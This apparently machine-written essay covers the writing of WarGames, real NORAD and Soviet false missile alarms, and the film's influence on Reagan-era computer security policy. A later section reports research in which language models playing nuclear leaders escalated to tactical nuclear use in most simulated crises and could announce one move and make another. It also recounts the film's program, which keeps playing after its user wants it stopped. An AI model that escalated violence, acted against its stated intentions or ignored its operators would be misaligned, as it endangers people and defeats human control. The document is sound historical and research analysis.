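# Walter F. Parkes and WarGames: computers and nuclear risk in the popular imagination

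## Walter Parkes and the making of WarGames

Walter F. Parkes (born 1951) is an American screenwriter and film producer. He and Lawrence Lasker wrote *WarGames* (1983), a thriller about a teenager who dials into a military computer, thinks he has found an unreleased video game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it on its opening weekend, and people still cite it in arguments about hackers, computer security and the use of AI in nuclear command.

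Parkes roomed with Lasker at Yale and graduated in 1973. His documentary about American Nazis, *The California Reich* (1975), earned an Oscar nomination. He received a second nomination for *WarGames* and a third for *Awakenings*, which he produced with Lasker. By then he was moving from writing to producing. In 1994 he and his wife and business partner, Laurie MacDonald, helped build the new studio DreamWorks, where he ran the motion picture division. He produced films including *Gladiator*, *Men in Black* and *Minority Report*. The films he has written or produced have grossed more than $6 billion, according to *Walter Parkes*, a conference biography from the ASU+GSV Summit. He later turned to education and co-founded Dreamscape Learn, which makes virtual-reality lessons with Arizona State University.

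### A script with no computers in it

Most of what is known about the writing of *WarGames* comes from interviews that Parkes, Lasker and their informants gave 25 to 40 years later. The accounts agree on the main steps but are less reliable on dates and on who deserves credit.

The project began in 1979 as *The Genius*. Lasker, then a script reader at Orion Pictures, had seen a television special that included the physicist Stephen Hawking. He recalled in Wired's 2008 oral history of *WarGames* that he thought Hawking might one day find the unified field theory, a single account of nature's basic forces, but be unable to tell anyone because of his advancing paralysis. Hawking would need a successor, and Lasker imagined a juvenile delinquent whose real problem was that nobody noticed how smart he was.

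Parkes had been thinking about a similar boy. On StarTalk's *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War*, a 2023 podcast for the film's 40th anniversary, he said the idea came from a book about a middle-class family, in Kansas as he remembered it, whose child turned out to be a super genius. The two writers put their characters together, pairing a boy who needed a mentor with a dying scientist who needed an heir.

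Parkes and Lasker still had no plot. Parkes told MovieWeb in 2008 that they looked for one "more as reporters", which suited Lasker's background in journalism and his own in documentaries. The description seems fair, because most of the film's main plot devices came from people they talked to.

### What the informants added

Peter Schwartz, a futurist at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), gave the writers the link between the boy and the military. Lasker had phoned SRI the week after they got their deal, and the institute arranged about five meetings for them. Schwartz told them about a new subculture of very bright young people who would soon be known as hackers. The computer games they liked were mostly about blowing up the world, and SRI was running computerized war games for the armed forces. Lasker said on StarTalk that Schwartz told them the military was trying to build on what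 the game company Atari was doing, and that this was where the kid and the scientist would meet.

Lasker and Parkes still needed a way for a boy in his bedroom to reach a military computer. Keith Critchlow, who had made *The California Reich* with Parkes, told them that computers could exchange data over ordinary phone lines. Each computer needed a modem, which turns data into sounds for the telephone and back again. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker said that he and Parkes had had no idea this was possible, and that it "made it click".

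Hackers taught the writers a method in which a computer dials every number in an area in turn and lets each one ring a couple of times. When a modem picks up, the software records the number so that the hacker can call back. The journalist Kaplan (2016) reports in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* that the writers' friend called this "demon-dialing". John Draper, a well-known early phone hacker who also advised the filmmakers, called it scanning. It is now usually called war dialing, after the film.

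David Scott Lewis, a college-age hacker in Los Angeles, was probably the most useful of these informants. He met the writers through a friend who was a secretary at their talent agency. Lewis told Fisher, in *Q&A*, that he showed Parkes a live hack, which he still declines to identify. He also took late-night calls. When Lasker asked how to make a computer play against itself, Lewis told him to enter zero as the number of players, and the film's climax depends on that line.

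Lewis and the writers disagree about how closely the hero is based on him. Lewis says the character owes more to him than to anyone else "by far". Lasker called him a model though "not exactly the inspiration", and Parkes told MovieWeb that the boy was an amalgamation of several kids they had met. The writers' version is easier to believe, since the clever misfit was in the premise before they met Lewis. Lewis has also been inconsistent about dates. He told MEL Magazine that he met the writers around the time of Reagan's "Star Wars" missile-defense plan, but Reagan announced that plan in March 1983, three months before the film opened. The date he gave Fisher, 1978 or 1979, fits much better.

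Parkes supports Lewis on one point. Lewis remembers proposing a story about laser weapons in space, and Parkes told Wired that in one draft the boy's computer friend, "Uncle Ollie", turns out to be OLI, the Omnipresent Laser Interceptor, an orbiting weapon run by an intelligent program. The writers dropped the idea as too speculative.

### Willis Ware and the NORAD computer

The writers settled on a target belonging to NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command. This joint US-Canadian command is responsible for warning the two countries' leaders of an attack by aircraft or missiles. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. NORAD's command post at the time was deep inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and the writers doubted that anyone would believe a teenager could phone it.

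Lasker lived a few blocks from the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica that does much of its work for the Air Force. By Kaplan's account, RAND's public affairs office put him in touch in 1980 with Willis Ware, a computer engineer who had been warning officials about networked computers since 1967. Ware told Lasker and Parkes that military computers were supposed to be closed to the outside, but that some officers liked to work from home on weekends and left a port open, so anyone who dialed the right number could get in.

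Lasker calls this a "back door", which blurs a useful distinction between an open port and a back door in the stricter sense. An open port is a line somebody has left connected for convenience. A back door is a hidden way past a system's normal access checks, such as a secret password that a programmer builds in and tells nobody about. The film's hero needs both a phone line to reach the machine and a secret password to get into it.

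On StarTalk, Lasker also said that Ware "had actually designed the computer system in NORAD". Kaplan makes the weaker claim that Ware helped design the software. Published accounts of Ware's career don't support either claim. In an interview with Walden, published as *Willis H. Ware* (2011), Ware described helping to build John von Neumann's computer at Princeton and then RAND's version of it, the Johnniac, before spending years as a manager and an adviser to the Air Force. He never mentioned designing anything for NORAD. No such job appears in RAND's *Willis Ware, Computer Pioneer, Helped Build Early Machines and Warned About Security* (2013), the National Academy of Engineering's tribute by Rich (2015), or the IEEE Computer Society's biography, *Willis Howard Ware*.

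The obituary doesn't mention Ware designing NORAD's computer, but that doesn't prove he didn't, particularly since he had a top-secret clearance. The story probably comes from his time at RAND, where he helped set up an offshoot, the System Development Corporation. Baum (1981), in *The System Builders*, traces that company's origins to air-defense work. Over decades of retelling, helping to set up the company could easily have become designing NORAD's computer. Without better evidence, the claim is best left out of Ware's biography.

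Even so, Ware was a good witness on remote access. He told Walden that Joss, a service RAND ran on the Johnniac before retiring the machine in the mid-1960s, had about a dozen users, some of whom dialed in from Air Force installations. So he had seen the military reach a computer by telephone some 15 years before the writers asked him about it. The only evidence on whether NORAD's own warning computers ever had an open line is what the writers remember Ware telling them.

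### The general

Lieutenant Colonel Duncan Wilmore, an Air Force public information officer who later had a small part in the film, eventually let Parkes and Lasker join a VIP tour of Cheyenne Mountain. Wired dates the visit to the summer of 1980, although Lasker remembers most of the research happening in 1979. As the tour ended, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, put a hand on each writer's neck, said he understood they were writing a movie about him, and took them for a drink.

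Hartinger liked their theme. Lasker told MEL Magazine that the general complained of constant pressure from the Defense Department to speed things up by getting "humans out of the loop". A human is in the loop when a machine can't carry out a decision until a person approves it. Hartinger said that there had been false alarms and that he slept well because he was in charge. One false alarm, in November 1979, made the evening news while the writers were at work and reassured them that audiences would find the plot believable. By Lasker's account, the warning about machines was in the script before the tour. Hartinger agreed with it, and the writers modeled the film's General Beringer on him.

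### From script to film

The scientist changed most in production. The writers had named him Stephen Falken, kept him similar to Hawking, and imagined John Lennon in the part. Lennon had shown interest through an intermediary, and Lasker was writing Falken's first scene in December 1980 when a friend called with the news of Lennon's murder. Universal Pictures then grew nervous about a technical film its executives didn't fully understand, and the project moved to United Artists. The director Martin Brest objected to putting a man in a wheelchair in a war room because Stanley Kubrick's nuclear satire *Dr. Strangelove* had already done so, and Falken became an able-bodied computer scientist.

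United Artists fired Brest a few weeks into shooting and brought in John Badham. Badham watched footage of the hero changing a girl's school grades and decided the two kids weren't having any fun, so he made the whole film lighter. The boy in the original script was more alienated, and Parkes has since wondered whether he and Lasker were writing toward a false stereotype of people who liked computers. Badham also cut the long login procedures that his technical advisers wanted, because he thought the audience would leave before the hero logged in.

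### The story

The film opens with a launch order reaching a missile silo. One of the two officers on duty refuses to turn his key without confirmation by phone. The order turns out to be a drill, which many other crews also fail. John McKittrick, the engineer in charge of NORAD's computers, argues for replacing the crews with a machine that can launch the missiles, and he prevails over General Beringer's objections. The machine is the WOPR, short for War Operation Plan Response, which continually simulates wars and learns from them.

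In Seattle, a bright and bored high school student named David Lightman sets his home computer to dial numbers in Sunnyvale, California, in search of a game company. One system answers without identifying itself. It lists games from chess to Global Thermonuclear War, but David can't start any of them. Two older hackers explain back doors to him. The first game on the list is Falken's Maze, so David reads everything he can find about Falken, a supposedly dead AI researcher, and guesses that the password is the name of Falken's dead son, Joshua. He then plays Global Thermonuclear War, taking the Soviet side and targeting American cities.

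At NORAD, the simulated missiles look real on the warning screens. David hangs up, but the program inside the WOPR, also called Joshua, keeps playing to win because it can't tell the simulation from reality. It adds Soviet bombers and submarines, and NORAD raises its alert level. The FBI arrests David, and McKittrick thinks he is a Soviet agent. David slips out of the mountain with a tourist group and, with his classmate Jennifer, finds Falken living under another name off the Oregon coast. Falken thinks nuclear war is inevitable and has stopped caring, but they persuade him to come back.

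By then the screens show a massive Soviet strike. Falken and the teenagers persuade the officers to hold back the counterattack until the first warheads are due to land, and three bases on the target list report that they are unharmed. But Joshua is still trying to finish its game, and starts working out the launch codes by trial and error. The silos no longer have crews who could refuse to launch, and cutting the computer off would trigger a launch. David and Falken get the program to play tic-tac-toe against itself, and every game ends in a draw. Joshua then runs through all its war plans, finds no winner in any of them, concludes that "the only winning move is not to play", and proposes a game of chess.

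### What was real and what was not

The break-in is the best-researched part of the film. War dialing, open phone lines and programmers' back doors all existed, and Draper, a technical assistant on set, told Wired that finding a game company by scanning was realistic. Falken's publications are fictional but modeled on real work. In *Falken's Maze*, Grasso (2016) points to a magazine article shown briefly on screen, "Poker and Armageddon", about bluffing in a nuclear standoff. Its background is the work of RAND analysts who applied game theory to nuclear war from about 1950. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does.

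Draper called the WOPR "silly". NORAD had computers for processing missile warnings, but it had no machine that controlled the missiles or talked with visitors. John Wood, who plays Falken, also voiced Joshua. The designer based the prop cabinet on old tabulating machines and military office furniture, and during filming a crew member sat inside it typing on an Apple II.

The huge war room was also invented, and Lasker found the real command center far less exciting. The filmmakers generated the maps and missile tracks on Hewlett-Packard computers, which took seven months at about a minute per frame, and projected them onto the set's screens from behind. William Lord, an Air Force officer who served at NORAD a few years later, told Wired that the film made him wonder where NORAD could get displays like that.

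*WarGames* opened in the United States on June 3, 1983. It cost $12 million and took in about $80 million in the US and Canada, the fifth-highest total of the year, and nearly $125 million worldwide. It was nominated for Oscars for cinematography, sound and original screenplay, but Parkes and Lasker lost the screenplay award to Horton Foote's *Tender Mercies*. Wired reports that audiences applauded when the computer gave up on nuclear war and suggested a game of chess.

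## The film's computer, real false alarms and the decision to launch

*WarGames* combines four failures. An outsider gets into a military computer. NORAD's screens show a simulation as if it were a real attack. Officials have taken the crews out of the missile silos. And the program keeps playing to win after David, who started the game, has hung up and wants it to stop. Any of these could happen without the others, and they need different remedies. Better passwords would have kept David out, but they wouldn't stop a training exercise from appearing on the live screens. Crews in the silos could not have corrected the screens, though some might have refused to fire.

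The WOPR works as an image of automated command because one machine plans the wars, fills the warning displays and fires the missiles. The director, John Badham, encouraged that reading in an interview excerpted in TCM's *War Games*, saying that the "more authority we delegate to computers, the more things we are abdicating".

### Should the crews go?

The film argues against automation. McKittrick replaces the silo crews with an electronic relay because 22% of them failed the opening drill. The president would still decide whether to launch, and the computers would take over only after that order. But a relay can't judge whether an order makes sense, so the crews' hesitation, which McKittrick counted as a defect, was also a safeguard.

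The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the missile crews would have saved anyone. An officer in a silo sees an order and a code but has no radar screen to check them against. By McKittrick's own figures, 78% of the crews would have turned their keys, which would still have meant war. In the film, the officers at NORAD hold back the counterattack, and McKittrick never proposed to replace them.

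McKittrick also has a serious argument from deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making retaliation look certain. An enemy who learns that a fifth of the crews won't fire has less to fear. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

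In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system for nuclear retaliation, called Perimeter, because its planners feared that an American strike would kill the country's leaders before they could respond. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (Burr, 2012), if contact with the leadership was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos. Such a system makes retaliation more certain after a real attack, but it can also make retaliation more likely after a false alarm.

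The film doesn't settle this argument, because Joshua ends the crisis itself, which is odd for a story about keeping people in charge. The ending also depends on the goal Joshua's designer gave it. Joshua stops because it looks for a way to win and finds none. A program built to lose less badly than the other side could run the same simulations and choose war.

The value of human judgment in the decision to launch depends partly on how often warnings are false. NORAD had several false alarms while Parkes and Lasker were working on the script.

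### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning displays. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, a White House memo, forwarded the explanation Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter. The displays showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed something was wrong. The warning satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars were tracking nothing. The duty officers conferred and dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alert.

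Others had already acted on the warning. Burr reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would run a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces, but Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites a *New York Times* report that missile bases did go on a low-level alert. Brown was better placed to know, though he also had reason to reassure the president.

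According to Burr, NORAD was running the simulation to test its computers, and the data crossed into the regular display for reasons nobody could explain. Burr calls the newspapers' claim that somebody had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. Hartinger (1980), the general who took the screenwriters for a drink, told the Air Force's chief of staff that investigators had spent four months on the problem and could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The remedy was to keep testing away from the live system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, records that NORAD had built a separate test site in Colorado Springs.

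This is the closest real case to the film, because the screens showed a simulation, though there was no intruder. McKittrick's relay, as he described it, would have done nothing, because nobody asked the president for an order. A relay connected directly to NORAD's warning display would have launched the missiles unless it also required confirmation from the satellites and radars. The officers' check was simple enough to automate, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

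### The faulty chip, June 1980

Brown told Carter after the November alarm that the system had worked as designed, since people could override the computer's mistake. He was much less confident seven months later. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), he described three new false warnings in two weeks and called the situation "very serious".

The first false alarm, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. The second began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, when SAC's display showed two incoming missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display reached 2,020 missiles after six minutes. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen also began to show missiles, and it soon listed 220 that had supposedly landed. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display. On 6 June the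 fault came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes.

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, written for the Senate Armed Services Committee, Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were open. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screens looked normal because they received their data by another route, and the staff there could not see what they were sending out.

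Officers at the command posts caught the error within minutes. No satellite or radar had detected anything, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of an attack, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. A launch system connected to SAC's display would have launched in response to 2,020 missiles that didn't exist. A system that checked the sensors first would again have done nothing. But automatic checks can also fail. After 3 June, engineers changed the software to recognize the fault, but the change didn't prevent the alarm on 6 June.

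People can also pass on a warning automatically. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of an attack, and did so before anyone had compared the sources. NORAD and SAC afterward changed those instructions to require the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's message with the data coming straight from the sensors.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a war. Starting bomber engines falls far short of launching an attack, and nobody had ever convened the conference that brings in the president. But GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

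The senators were right about how many steps remained, but those steps worked in favorable conditions. Burr cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. His argument is plausible. By the senators' account, the Soviets launched a submarine missile during a training exercise in March 1980, and its possible path was unusual enough that senior commanders were brought into a conference. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have shown real launches at the same time as the false alarm.

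One of the senators' recommendations was to keep the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from the people who respond to it. Everyone they asked agreed, although they found little formal study of the question. The WOPR does both jobs, so the mistake that creates the false attack also drives the response.

### Two memories that may have shifted

Lasker has recalled the false alarm on the evening news as a three-minute alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that test data went into the live system for three minutes, and that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. Brown's figure of under six minutes is the time the duty officers took to dismiss the threat. None of the 1980 alerts lasted three minutes. Lasker could have mixed in details from 1980, when he and Parkes were still doing research, but November 1979 fits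 his memory best. The foundation also credits that incident with inspiring the film, which overstates its role because the writers were already working on the story.

A more famous memory has a similar problem. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a 3 a.m. call reporting an all-out Soviet attack and was a minute from calling the president when he learned it was a false alarm. Burr dates the call to 9 November 1979, but researchers have since questioned the story, and a 3 a.m. call fits 3 June 1980 better.

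### Petrov, September 1983

The best-known false alarm came nearly four months after the film opened. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, well before ground radar could have confirmed an attack. He later said he didn't expect the United States to start a war with five missiles and didn't trust the new system. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

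Much of this rests on interviews that Petrov gave years later, whereas Brown wrote to Carter within days or weeks. Petrov also had no authority to launch; his job was to pass on a judgment, and his superiors might have reached the right one without him. Still, his case is the strongest of the three for human judgment. The American officers could see at once that their satellites and radars disagreed with the display. In Petrov's case the satellites were the source of the error, and he had to decide before any other sensor could help. A relay connected only to the satellites would have launched, while waiting for radar would have prevented the launch but used up most of the warning time the satellites provided. Perimeter, as Burr describes it, wouldn't have acted either, since no bombs had exploded and the leadership was still in contact.

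The timing made the alarm more dangerous. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) collects the American records on Soviet fears that autumn. A later review for the president's intelligence advisers concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely believed the United States was planning a first strike, though CIA analysts had doubted this in 1984. If the later review is right, Petrov's superiors were inclined to believe a warning.

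### AI in warning, advice and launch

AI could enter nuclear command at several points. A warning system could use it to decide whether a flash or a radar track is a missile. A president's staff could ask it what an attack means and how to respond. A government could also give it launch authority, which is the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. Today's promises mostly concern this last use, but a person who must approve a launch is formally in the loop even if software has chosen everything they see.

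Officers caught the errors in the NORAD cases because they could compare the processed message with the separate satellite and radar data. If an AI warning system merged all of it into one assessment, they could still say no, but they would have much less to base that decision on.

Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). In late 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is a political statement with no provision for inspections. The UN General Assembly passed a nonbinding resolution in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command. As of late 2026, no treaty covers the subject, and neither the American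 law nor the agreement with China prohibits using AI for warning or advice.

### Payne's simulated crises

The best-known recent evidence on how AI might advise a leader comes from Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

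Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule made an already extreme move more severe. No model picked any of the eight options that involved making concessions. GPT-5.2's behavior varied most with the setting. It used tactical weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne warns that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other features of those scenarios.

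Commentators have reported one of Payne's figures loosely. AI Frontiers, for example, describes the models as having "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which include alerts and posturing. Still, Payne (2026) says in *Shall we play a game?*, a blog post named after Joshua's question, that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in almost all the games.

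All three companies have since released newer models, and the percentages may not apply to them. The choice of model matters less than how the games differed from the film. Joshua stops because it concludes that nuclear war has no winner, but every one of Payne's games had a winner, most of them by knockout, so his models had no reason to reach the same conclusion.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found evidence that such features of a game matter. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the objectives players are given, rather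 than from models learning from writing about war that is full of threats and short on compromise. They don't claim to have settled the question, because they ran each version only a few times and also let players write their own moves, where Payne gave a menu.

The uncertainty itself is a problem for a government considering such a system. An adviser that is cautious until someone gives it a goal would be cautious in most tests but might not be in a real crisis, which comes with objectives and deadlines.

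AI Frontiers makes a different objection, that no government would give a computer the decision to launch. Leaders don't give up their most important power, especially authoritarian leaders. There are no nuclear wars to train a system on, and an enemy could try to fool it with false data. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. The argument is persuasive about launch authority in peacetime, although a secret project wouldn't appear among published requests. But Soviet leaders accepted a great deal of automation in Perimeter once they feared that they might not live to give the order, though they kept a few officers in the bunker.

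The article's larger concern is how little time people will have. It puts the time traditionally available to check an attack and choose a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Maneuvering hypersonic weapons, which can get closer before anyone detects them, could cut that to less than 10 minutes. In November 1979 the duty officers needed nearly six minutes to dismiss a reported attack that their satellites and radars had not detected.

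## Whether the film changed American computer security policy

*WarGames* has a reputation for changing government policy on computer security. The fullest version of the story is in Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on Saturday, 4 June 1983. The following Wednesday, in a meeting with officials and members of Congress, he put down his notes and described the plot. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". Officials worked on memos and studies, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of government telecommunications and computers.

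Kaplan says his evidence comes from interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. The documents confirm the screening, the meeting and the directive, but most of the account of what happened in between relies on participants' memories.

### Testing Kaplan's account

The screening certainly took place. It appears in the White House's *Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), a log of the president's movements, and the Reagan Library's list of films the Reagans watched gives the same date. Lasker, whose parents used to have the Reagans to dinner, arranged it. He told MEL Magazine that he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway, signaled that he would call, and phoned her office the next day.

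Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the room, remembers that everyone was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor, referring to the scene in which David uses the ring from a soda can to get a payphone to work, said that it could and that he had done it himself. Nancy Reagan's question is almost word for word the one that, in Kaplan's account, the president asked Vessey four days later. The president may have repeated her question, or people may have mixed up the two stories in retelling them.

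Weinberg thought she was asking about a computer malfunction that nearly starts a nuclear war. Kaplan thinks Reagan was asking whether somebody could break into the military's computers. Only the second worry leads naturally to a directive on computer security. In The Washington Times (2018), Weinberg summarized the film as the story of a computer that goes haywire and a teenager who saves the day, and did not mention that the teenager had broken into the computer.

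The 8 June meeting also took place. The White House's *Briefing Papers for President's Scheduled Appointments* (1983) list Vessey as a participant, and an attendance memo names 16 members of Congress, the number Kaplan gives. The agenda was the recent economic summit in Williamsburg and a new American position for arms talks with the Soviet Union. It didn't include the film or computers, but this doesn't contradict Kaplan's account, because staff wrote the agenda beforehand and he describes a digression. The papers do rule out a popular embellishment, repeated in the film newsletter *AMMC #2*, that Reagan was so frightened that he held the meeting to discuss what the film meant for national security.

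The evidence for the question to Vessey is thinner. According to a forum post by mahatmakanejeeves (2023), *On June 3, 1983, "WarGames" premiered*, a 1991 book by the Reagan biographer Lou Cannon described the president recounting the plot, and Kaplan added the question in 2016. A forum post is a weak source, but if it is right, the question on which the whole claim depends took 33 years to appear in print, whereas the digression appeared within eight.

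The date of Vessey's answer is the hardest to establish. Exactly a week after the meeting, Reagan spoke to a parent-teacher convention in Albuquerque and got back to the White House after 4 p.m. He then met the secretaries of state and defense and several others, but White House staff didn't list Vessey among them. The main pages of the diary show no separate meeting with him between 9 and 16 June. Vessey could have answered at the National Security Council meeting on the 16th, so "one week" may be approximately right.

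Kaplan reports that Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who dealt with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Latham supplied the answer and later drafted NSDD-145, which makes him the strongest connection between the film and the directive. But he replied within days that the problem was worse than the president thought, so he must have been worried about it already.

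Kaplan describes the next fifteen months only in general terms, as memos, working groups, studies and meetings. A 1983 memo that gave the president's question as the reason for a study would be strong evidence for his case, but he doesn't quote one in his narrative.

### A policy already on its way

Willis Ware, who advised the screenwriters, had been giving the government the same warning since 1967. That April, shortly before the Defense Department launched the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, he presented the paper "Security and Privacy in Computer Systems". He argued that a computer in an isolated room is easy to protect, but that once many people share it from unprotected places, someone with the right skills can get in and move around in it freely. Ware was especially worried because defense contractors wanted permission to keep classified and unclassified files on the same machine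 to save money.

According to Kaplan, the paper annoyed Lawrence Roberts, the network's chief scientist. Roberts begged his superior not to impose a security requirement, which he compared to making the Wright brothers carry twenty passengers on their first airplane. Networks then spread for years without much protection. In 1970 a Defense Department task force chaired by Ware also gave the warning officially, in a classified report on how to secure shared computers.

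Spying gave officials another reason to worry. In the late 1970s, NSA technicians traced President Carter's supposedly secure telephone lines and found that his calls passed over microwave links, which the Soviets could have intercepted. Carter had issued PD-24, a directive on protecting telecommunications, in 1977. Toward the end of Carter's term, the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, set up a Computer Security Center on orders from the Pentagon office that Latham would later run. The center published its criteria for rating secure computers in August 1983, too soon after the film's release for the film to have influenced them much.

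NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), largely revises and extends Carter's policy. Reagan continued the useful programs begun under PD-24, gave the work of its two committees to new bodies, and canceled the rest. An earlier executive order had already made the secretary of defense responsible for communications security, and Reagan added computers to that responsibility. The directive focuses throughout on foreign intelligence services, with terrorists and criminals as further possible threats, and doesn't mention teenagers or a computer starting a war.

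The directive would probably have been issued without the film, because Latham, the older policy and the fear of Soviet interception were already in place. The film may well have hastened it, since a question from the president gets more attention than a technical paper. Still, fifteen months isn't obviously fast, and nobody knows when the directive would otherwise have come. The film's clearest effect was that officials could explain an obscure technical weakness by referring to a movie that millions of people had seen.

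Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that no single text or movie has had a more direct impact on American cybersecurity policy than WarGames. Few movies have affected that policy at all, so his claim could be true even if the film's impact was modest.

Weinberg's testimony is about nuclear policy, so it doesn't settle whether the film changed computer security policy. He wrote in The Washington Times that *WarGames* was the only film he knew to have affected Reagan's thinking in office, but that it reinforced Reagan's views rather than changed them. He told MEL Magazine that movies did not shape Reagan's policies on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons. The chronology supports him. In *Lou Cannon on Ronald Reagan*, Cannon writes that Reagan's nuclear fears crystallized during a tour of NORAD's headquarters on 31 July 1979, almost four years before he saw the film.

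### What Reagan ordered

NSDD-145 required agencies to secure any system that handled classified information, and to protect other sensitive government information in proportion to the threat and the damage its loss could do. A steering group of senior officials, chaired by the president's national security adviser, would oversee the work. Below it, a committee drawn from more than a dozen departments and agencies, and chaired by Latham's office, would write the detailed policies.

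The NSA's director became "National Manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computers. He could examine government systems for weaknesses, approve all security standards and equipment, and run a center to certify that systems were safe. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, would issue public computer security standards, but only those the steering group approved.

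Latham gave the NSA this role because he had worked there and believed that no other federal agency knew both how to break into such systems and how to protect them. The NSA did have this expertise, but it also had a conflict of interest. Kaplan reports that some NSA managers were reluctant to fix flaws in commercial products because foreign targets used the same products, and the flaws made those targets easier to spy on.

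Kaplan overstates the NSA's new powers when he writes that the directive put it in charge of every computer in the country, including business and personal ones. Under the directive, the government would encourage, advise and, "where appropriate", assist private companies. The NSA could not inspect another department's facilities without permission from that department's head, and it had to notify agencies before monitoring their communications. Critics still had good reason for concern, because a secretive intelligence agency would approve security standards for civilian departments, and the steering group could identify private information it considered important to national security.

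Accounts also differ on whether the directive was classified. Kaplan calls it confidential in his book and classified in his article, yet nearly every paragraph is marked "(U)", for unclassified. A scan of the White House original has "Confidential" markings on its pages and a later declassification stamp, and paragraph 12 is missing from the released text. The directive as a whole was therefore classified, at the lowest of the three standard levels. The missing paragraph is probably the reason, since a document takes the classification of its most sensitive part.

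Reagan established the committee in NSDD-145, and in July 1987 one of its policies gave agencies five years to add access controls to computers whose users weren't all entitled to see the same information. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush replaced the directive and renamed the committee. MEL Magazine is therefore wrong that privacy concerns kept the committee from ever being formed. Those concerns did lead Congress to cut back the NSA's authority, which may be how the mistake arose.

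Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, led the opposition. He objected to giving an agency built to spy on foreigners a role in the daily lives of Americans. The opposition led to the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988. It made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for security standards on unclassified federal computers, with technical advice from the NSA, which kept its role in protecting classified and military systems. Representative Dan Glickman of Kansas introduced the bill, and Brooks's committee was one of those that shaped it, though Kaplan credits Brooks with writing the law.

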